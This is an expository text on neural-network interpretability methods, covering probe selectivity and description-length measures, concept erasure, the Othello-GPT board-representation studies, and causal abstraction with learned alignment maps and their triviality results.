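For parts of speech, a multilingual version of BERT showed a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. In Turkish the estimate was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because $c(R)$ can't contain more information than $R$, so the negative estimate reflects how hard it was to train good probes on the available data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and that the field had hardly begun to define ease of extraction.

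### Comparing with random labels

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed one way to allow for the power of a probe. In a *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. "Dog" might always be a verb, and "ran" always an adjective. Since these tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as

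$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can also learn nearly any tags we give it, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

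Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also see the control task as unlike language because it removes all ambiguity, so "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model by prompting it. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, and selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A model that makes word identity easy to read also makes random tags easy to learn.

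The analyst still has to decide what the control task should hold constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper uses one control that gives all states at a position the same random label, to test whether the probe does more than recognise positions. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control. A control based on words, like Hewitt and Liang's, would not have tested for reliance on position.

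### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a trained probe's predictions to shorten the message. A label the probe gives probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one it gives 0.1 takes about 3.3. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message but doesn't have it, so the total also includes the bits needed to convey the probe.

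One way to pay is to send the probe itself. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's parameters $\theta$, and training produces a new distribution $\beta$. The *variational code* has length

$$L^{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[C(\theta)], \qquad C(\theta) = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

The KL term measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$, and is the code length needed to send the probe. The other term is the code length $C(\theta)$ needed to send the labels using a probe with parameters $\theta$, averaged over $\beta$.

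The *online code* avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any model, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each when there are $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block. If $B_j$ is block number $j$ out of $S$, and $q_j$ is the probe they use to send it, the total length is

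$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_k \mid h_k)}$$

If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, most of the blocks take few bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with these measures, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
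|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags takes far more bits. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but their description length was never shorter. The two remedies don't always agree, however, since layer 2 does better than layer 1 on selectivity but worse on description length.

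The argument of Pimentel and colleagues doesn't apply to description length, which can change when we recode the activations. An invertible scramble preserves the mutual information but can make the pattern much harder to learn. The result therefore depends on which probe is learning the pattern. Alice and Bob must agree in advance on the type of probe and, depending on the code, on either its prior or its random seed, training procedure and block sizes. The ten probes that gave stable results were all small perceptrons.

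Even the choice of code can change which network does better. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, encoding the labels with the online code took 55 kbits using the trained network's second layer and 65 using the random copy's. With the variational code, the random copy did slightly better, at 54.3 kbits against 56.8. In nearly all their other comparisons, the trained network did better with both codes.

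It is also unclear why a perceptron should be used to measure how easy a variable is to extract. The network's later layers would have to extract it, and that may be hard for them even if it is easy for a probe. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information in a convenient format may still not count as a representation if it never reaches the parts of the system that could use it.

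### Erasing the variable

A more direct test is to remove a variable from the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, testing, for example, whether it needs information about parts of speech to predict words. They found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much BERT's performance depended on it. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the network uses what the probe finds.

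This test requires a way to erase one variable and leave everything else as it was. *LEACE* (2023) derives an exact formula for the smallest change to the activations $X$ that removes their covariance with a variable $Z$, when we know $Z$ for each example:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\, \Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\, (Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

$\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the activations and the variable, and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the variable's own covariance. For a yes-or-no variable, this shifts the activations in the "yes" and "no" groups so that both groups have the same average.

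We can apply the formula to the two-unit layer from earlier, which encodes "question" and "past tense" along its two diagonals. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the average for questions minus the average for other sentences is (0.71, 0.71). The formula subtracts half of this from every question and adds half to every other sentence. All present-tense sentences then end up at (0.35, 0.35) and all past-tense sentences at (−0.35, 1.06), so the layer still encodes tense but not whether the sentence is a question.

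When we don't know $Z$ for new examples, we need a rule that works from the activations alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

$$r(X) = X - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (X - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The rule rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, uses the projection $P$ to remove whatever is correlated with the variable, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no variable it removes at most one direction. Afterwards, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, a condition called *linear guardedness*.

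This guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose we try to erase from the original two-unit layer whether *exactly one* of the two facts holds. The average activations are (0, 0.71) whether this is true or false, so the covariance is zero and the formula changes nothing. But unit 2 is 0.71 exactly when the variable is true, so a small nonlinear network could recover it perfectly. If the model's behaviour stays the same after we "erase" this variable, we have learned nothing about whether the model uses it.

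The population of inputs matters too. Among questions only, "exactly one fact holds" means the same as "not past tense", which a linear probe can easily detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task. The analyst also chooses what to preserve during erasure. One alternative to LEACE keeps the covariance between the activations and the task labels, so that removing the variable harms performance less. Without such protection, behaviour may change because the erasure also removed something that was only correlated with the variable.

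### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The colour of the disc on a square can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

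In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, such as "E3", and never the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation of games.

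Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

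*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself from a record of the moves. This is less likely because the same kind of probe could not recover the board from the untrained network's activations, which should also preserve the moves. The probe might still compute part of the board when applied to the trained network.

Li and colleagues also used the probe to work out how to change the activations so that the probe would classify one square as a different colour, and then let the network continue. They counted as errors both the moves it predicted that were illegal on the altered board and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors with this intervention and 2.68 without it. For boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. So the activations that the probe read affected the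 network's moves.

### "Black" or "mine"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reused the same network and changed only the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
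| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference follows from how the two sets of labels are related. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $s$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then $m = cs$ is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and $c = ms$. If a layer stores $m$ and $s$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but can't multiply them to get $c$, while a probe with a hidden layer can. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those turns would have distinguished black from white. Li and colleagues' result therefore depended on their choice of labels and inputs and on the restriction to linear probes.

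Nanda and colleagues seem to have discovered the network's variable rather than fitted one to it. Their relabelling follows one simple rule with no adjustable parameters, and it adds no information about where the discs are. This is very different from searching through thousands of possible labellings until one works. The linear probe could also have failed with the new labels, as it had with the old ones.

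The rest of the network fits the new labels too. Some attention heads look only at the current player's past moves and others only at the opponent's, so both kinds switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes. A head that tracked black's moves would not switch. The labels also suit the task, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour.

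Interventions support the relative labels but don't exclude the absolute ones. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer to change a square from "yours" to "mine". This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. But the nonlinear method with black and white labels did almost as well, with 0.12. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, so in one sense the network represents both.

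The relabelling showed that the network stores the relative version in a linear form. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear may depend partly on the analyst. They imagine a neuron in a model of physics that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents distance squared, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravity uses. Linear form still matters for a reason that doesn't depend on the analyst. Each transformer block starts by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, so it can use a linear variable immediately but would first have to compute a product. This makes "mine" the better description of what the network has ready for use, though a block can also compute products.

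Researchers also choose which variable to look for, and the board is only one option. Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly encodes which discs have just been flipped, and that changing this encoding affects its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. It may have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left. Interventions on the board still work late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network probably uses the board among other things.

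Nanda and colleagues report at most 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. That baseline is too easy to beat, since guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a harder baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A probe could match it by tracking only who played where. The linear probe for black and white scores 74.5%, which is below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scores 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This comparison is better evidence than the original accuracy figures because it isolates the part of the board that requires working out flips.

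Other recent work suggests that the result isn't peculiar to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models. They report up to 99% accuracy with a method that doesn't need labelled boards, and very similar board features across the models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes earlier evidence that linear board representations appear even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. This agreement makes it less likely that the board representation is an accident of one training run, though all of these networks learned from the same game and all the analysts were looking for its board.

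### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for saying that activations represent a variable. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets them out, the activations must carry information about the variable, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the variable.

Probes are best suited to testing whether a network's activations carry information about a variable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that Harding links probes to a philosophical tradition in which smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature. But a network that never maps two inputs to the same activations carries information about everything the input determines. The test is therefore demanding only when we limit the probe and compare it with a suitable baseline. A probe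 can then establish that training made a variable available in a particular format.

A probe can't establish that a network uses the information the probe decodes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, which relies on how activations correlate with the world rather than on their later effects in the system. In Othello-GPT, the evidence of use came from interventions. Later methods replace the probe with an alignment map, which researchers can fit directly to the results of interventions.

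Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to test. *Representation in large language models* rejects it as a requirement, but Harding includes it because a representation should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Use and usability* shows why the format matters here. If we allow any decoder, and the activations determine the input, the best decoder never makes a mistake about the board, so nothing counts as a misrepresentation. If we allow only linear decoders, even the best one makes mistakes, and we can attribute these to the activations. But how often Othello-GPT misrepresents a square then depends on the labels. The rate is about 25% with black and white, and 0.4% with "mine" and "yours".

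To tell the network's mistakes from the probe's, we would have to check whether the network then chooses moves that fit the mistaken board. Li and colleagues came close to this when they edited the activations to describe boards that no legal game could reach. The network then predicted moves that were legal on those boards. They needed this intervention as well as a probe to show that the network's activations can be wrong about the game in a way that affects what it does.

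## Do interventions reveal which algorithm a network runs?

Editing Othello-GPT's activations changed its moves, which shows that those activations affect its output. The claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is stronger, because different algorithms can produce the same answers through different steps. Under the theory of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same result. How strict this test is depends on which matchings we allow.

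### Swapping values between runs

Here, an algorithm is a list of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a fixed value and applying the other rules as usual.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose we think the network computes $x+y$ at some location $L$ in its middle layers and then adds $z$. We run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at $L$, and paste them into $L$ during a run on (1, 2, 3). If we are right, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. Since the pasted activations come from another run, we don't need to know how the network encodes the number 9. There are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair them. If the network's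 output matches the algorithm's for every pair, $L$ plays the role of $x+y$.

Some pairs are better tests than others. An algorithm that starts by computing $y+z$ at $L$ also predicts 12 for this swap, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. If we copy from a run on (4, 5, 9) instead, the $y+z$ algorithm predicts 15, while the original still predicts 12.

The same paper applied the method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A version of BERT got 88.5% of the test cases right, and an older kind of network got 46.3%. BERT partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, while the weaker network did not match it at all. We would hope to see this difference if the method detects algorithms.

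The general condition compares two routes from an intervention to a result. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions. Then for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

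We can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its final state into a state of the algorithm. Or we can translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same result, including when we change nothing.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. In the paper's hand-built network, one hidden unit holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. These values are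 equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so the two units together represent the comparison within the first pair.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues, who built the 20° network, also trained a network on this task. They could not find groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match by rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

### Learning the coordinates

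Geiger, Wu and colleagues knew the right rotation for the 20° network because they had put it there. For trained networks they introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the recoding by trial and error. The analyst picks a layer, an algorithm, and the number of coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will occupy. The *alignment map* $\phi$ turns the layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$. It must be invertible, so that the analyst can edit the coordinates and turn them back into activations. The search then repeats these steps:

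1. Run the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
2. Recode both, and overwrite the coordinates that stand for the chosen variable, $V$, in the base run with those from the source run.
3. Turn the result back into activations and let the network finish from there.
4. Run the algorithm on $b$ with $V$ set to the value it has on $s$.
5. Adjust $\phi$, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

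If $V$ occupies the set of coordinates $K$, and $\bar{K}$ is the rest, the edited activations are

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_K,\ \phi(h_b)_{\bar{K}}\big)$$

The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy on $N$ new pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y\, p(y \mid h'_n) = A\big(b_n,\ V \leftarrow V(s_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ is the algorithm's output, and the bracket equals 1 when the network's most probable answer matches $A$. With two equally common answers, guessing gives about 50%.

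A probe learns from labels for the variable, but DAS learns only from the network's final answers after a swap. This has the advantage that the coordinates DAS finds must affect the output. Its weakness, as Sutter and colleagues point out, is that DAS mostly ignores how those coordinates translate into values of the variable. The search keeps a map that produces the right answers, however it produces them.

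### Two circuits for one task

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses two small circuits to show how much a map can do. Both take four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and solve the task with two pairs of objects. In circuit $M$, $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ equals $A_2$, $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3$ equals $A_4$, and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. Circuit $M^*$ has a variable $D_1$ that works like $B_1$, but nothing that works like $B_2$. Its other variable, $D_2$, is the answer to the whole task, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies $D_2$.

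| $A_1 = A_2$? | $A_3 = A_4$? | $B_1, B_2$ in $M$ | $D_1, D_2$ in $M^*$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

$M^*$ doesn't store $B_2$, but we can recover it, because $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1$ equals $D_2$. So we can invertibly recode $(D_1, D_2)$ as $(B_1, B_2)$.

Suppose all four inputs are 1, so both circuits output 1. If we set $B_1$ to 0 in $M$, $B_1$ no longer equals $B_2$ and the output becomes 0. The obvious counterpart in $M^*$ is to set $D_1$ to 0, but this doesn't change the output, which only copies $D_2$. By that test, $M^*$ does not implement $M$.

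We get a different answer if we recode first. The pair $(D_1, D_2) = (1, 1)$ becomes $(B_1, B_2) = (1, 1)$. We set $B_1$ to 0, which gives $(0, 1)$, and the third row of the table tells us that $M^*$ writes this as $(D_1, D_2) = (0, 0)$. When we put those values into the circuit, the output is 0, as in $M$. The same thing works for any inputs. To set $B_1$ to 0 in $M^*$, we hold $D_1$ at 0 and make $D_2$ equal 1 when $A_3$ differs from $A_4$. (For this case the paper prints a different operation, which holds $D_1$ at 1 and makes $D_2$ equal 1 when $A_3$ equals $A_4$. That operation sets $B_1$ to 1.)

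Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted recodings. $M^*$ implements $M$ if the class includes this recoding, but not if it includes only rotations, because "$D_1$ equals $D_2$" is not a weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$.

They acknowledge that one might feel strongly that $M^*$ does not run $M$'s algorithm. I think there is a good reason for this feeling. In $M$, the circuit itself makes the last comparison, between $B_1$ and $B_2$, but in $M^*$ our recoding makes it. The output of $M^*$ does not depend on $D_1$, so to "set $B_1$" we had to work out what the final answer should be and write it into $D_2$.

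### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that a recoding can do this in almost every case. Take any algorithm for a task and any network, and suppose that:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with all texts or all digital images of a given size;
- at every layer, different inputs give different activations;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it, with no ties;
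- the network is big enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own unit, in an order that fits the layers, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

Then there is an alignment map under which the network implements the algorithm for all interventions whose values come from real inputs, even if the network and the algorithm have only their answers in common.

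To see why, suppose the algorithm is circuit $M$ and the network is any network that solves the task. We choose a recoding in which each coordinate on its own uniquely identifies the input. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs, while a coordinate can take any real value. One coordinate stands for $B_1$, and since it identifies the input, it determines whether $A_1$ equals $A_2$.

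Let the base input be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source be (0, 1, 1, 1). After the swap, the coordinate for $B_1$ has the source's serial number and the other coordinates have the base's. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations the inverse map sends it to. From the mixture we can work out that $B_1$ is 0 and $B_2$ is 1, so $M$ outputs 0. We choose activations that make the network output 0 too, and the assumption about answers guarantees that some exist. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so there are uncountably many to choose from and we never run out of unused ones. Doing this for every mixture, at every layer that holds a variable, completes the map.

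Under this map the network passes every test, but the map itself runs $M$ and picks a network state that leads to the right answer. The network only has to produce the answer from that state. The theorem is harder to rebut than Putnam's argument about the rock, because the alignment maps in this proof satisfy a version of Chalmers's requirement for separate, causally related parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call it an even stronger triviality argument.

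Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers meet the assumption about distinct activations. Some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest probability, but this seems to be uncommon in practice. A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that a map exists. The map can be arbitrarily jagged and can use unlimited precision to tell inputs apart. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a finite number of examples, or that a learned map would work on other inputs.

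### Learned maps on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the map has to be learned. They used the task with two pairs of objects, where each object is a list of four numbers, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units until it was right more than 99% of the time. They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation space, and nonlinear maps built from a *reversible network*, a neural network whose steps can be undone. They used 1,280,000 interventions for the search and 10,000 new ones to measure IIA.

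With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs separately fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. An analyst would normally read this as evidence about where the network stores the two comparisons. But with nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to perfect in every layer. The most powerful maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks.

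The experiments on language models used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which the model must name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in the middle layer of Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

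Untrained models still reached perfect IIA at all four sizes. Nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with the trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models come to occupy fewer directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

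A model can fail a task and still score 100% for implementing an algorithm that solves it, because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures answers after swaps. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and an untrained model gives its usual answer, which is right only by chance. Randomly chosen pairs almost never include identical inputs, so an untrained model can have perfect IIA even though it breaks the condition for causal abstraction when the intervention changes nothing. Checking the model's ordinary accuracy as well as its IIA would catch this.

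That check doesn't help to choose between algorithms for a network that can do the task. In the most telling experiment here, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a particular algorithm, so they already knew which one was right. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if pairs 1 and 2 both match or if pairs 2 and 3 both match. One algorithm computes those two conditions and joins them with OR. The other checks whether pair 2 matches and whether at least one of pairs 1 and 3 does, then joins the results with AND. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables.

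| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the rival | Nonlinear map, the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions joined by OR | near-perfect | about 75% | near-perfect |
| Two conditions joined by AND | near-perfect | about 65% | near-perfect |

These scores come from the second layer, where training had placed the inner variables. With linear maps, they identified the right algorithm in both cases, but with nonlinear maps they did not distinguish between the two algorithms. This is strong evidence that a high IIA under a powerful map reveals little about which algorithm a network runs.

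### Where powerful maps fail

The nonlinear maps did not fit every algorithm, however. For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tried a third algorithm, which copies the first object into its inner variable and does all the comparing afterwards. Its IIA stayed near chance (50%) with every kind of map.

Sutter and colleagues checked whether the trained network had lost the identity of the first object. No two of 1,280,000 inputs gave the same activations, and this held across ten random seeds. But in the third layer, the smallest distance between the activations of two inputs that agreed on both comparisons was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one. So the first object's identity can in principle be recovered from the activations, but the network has nearly erased it. The maps could not recover it when trained on the full training set, where IIA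 never exceeded 55%. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 examples, a map reached over 99% on those examples. This looks like memorisation, which the theorem's proof also relies on.

The failure is consistent with the ordinary view that this network compares objects early and doesn't carry them forward to compare later. Although testing with learned nonlinear maps produces many false positives, a failure can therefore count against an algorithm, at least when the map has limited capacity and plenty of data to fit.

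How complex a map has to be also depends on how long the network has trained. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The small network for the two-pair task showed a similar trend. Training therefore seems to move the variable into a form that simple maps can use. This is a change in the network, since the analyst had the same maps available throughout.

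As with probes, the most powerful tools couldn't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, but simpler tools could. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear representation hypothesis for the sentence task because of these results, but can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. A failed search is only weak evidence that the algorithm is absent. In one of five additional training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the model learned the task but the search found no good alignment with either kind of map, probably because the search was poorly tuned.

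### Dormant pathways

Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't remove every problem. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swapping part of a rotated activation space can create an "interpretability illusion". In Sutter and colleagues' summary, the swap may change the model's behaviour by switching on a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the analyst was looking for.

A layer with three units shows how this could happen. The network copies a number $x$ to its output, which is computed as unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 holds $x$, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, but changing it would change the output. Unit 3 holds $x$ and is the unit the network normally uses.

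$$(u_1, u_2, u_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 2u_2 + u_3$$

Suppose we look for $x$ along the diagonal between units 1 and 2, and swap that coordinate from a run with $x = 1$ into a run with $x = 0$. The base activations are (0, 0, 0) and the source activations are (1, 0, 1). The source's component along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the edited activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. We would expect this output if the diagonal stored $x$. The output also matches what we would expect for any other pair of numbers, so the IIA is 100%.

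In an ordinary run, though, $x$ reaches the output through unit 3. The diagonal combines unit 1, which varies with $x$ but doesn't affect the output, with unit 2, which can affect the output but is normally constant. The swap makes unit 2 vary, which creates a pathway from $x$ to the output that the network doesn't otherwise use.

Wu and colleagues replied that same year that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) The definition matters in the three-unit network. If a variable is stored wherever an intervention controls the output, the diagonal and unit 3 both store $x$, but in the runs we were trying to explain, $x$ reached the output only through unit 3.

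Researchers usually want to know the latter, and an additional experiment can help. If we hold unit 2 at 0 during the swap, as it is in every ordinary run, swapping the diagonal no longer changes the output, while swapping unit 3 still does. More generally, we can check whether a swap puts the network into states that real inputs never produce. The proof of the theorem depends on such states to store its chosen answers. But the check is only a partial remedy. Setting $B_1$ in circuit $M^*$ gave the pair (0, 0), which the circuit produces whenever $A_1$ differs from $A_2$ and $A_3$ equals $A_4$, so the check would not rule out the claim that $M^*$ implements $M$.

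### Generalisation and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that under unrestricted maps a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They consider this a legitimate, minimal sense of "implements". The maps let us control the network completely through the algorithm's variables, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. If causal explanation is only about control, the maps provide everything it requires.

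They deny that every implementation in this sense is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do in cases we haven't seen, or after further training, and we can rarely list every case that belongs to a task. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she really uses the algorithm in circuit $M$, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should manage shapes and arrows as well, by feeding the arrows into the comparison she already makes for faces. An arbitrary map wouldn't support this prediction, because it was built around the old cases and nothing ensures that it treats arrows correctly. A map that follows how the system itself encodes things might support it. So the choice of maps should depend on which ones help with prediction, and the best class may differ between brains and networks, or between tasks.

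Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task. In one example, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who cite this work, say it helped to predict behaviour in cases where other methods could go wrong.

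They also see some support in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which they say show that the maps are hard to find even with reversible networks. That is accurate for the algorithm that stayed near 50%, but not for the others. Reversible networks found excellent maps for the algorithm with two comparisons, and good ones even when the network being studied was untrained.

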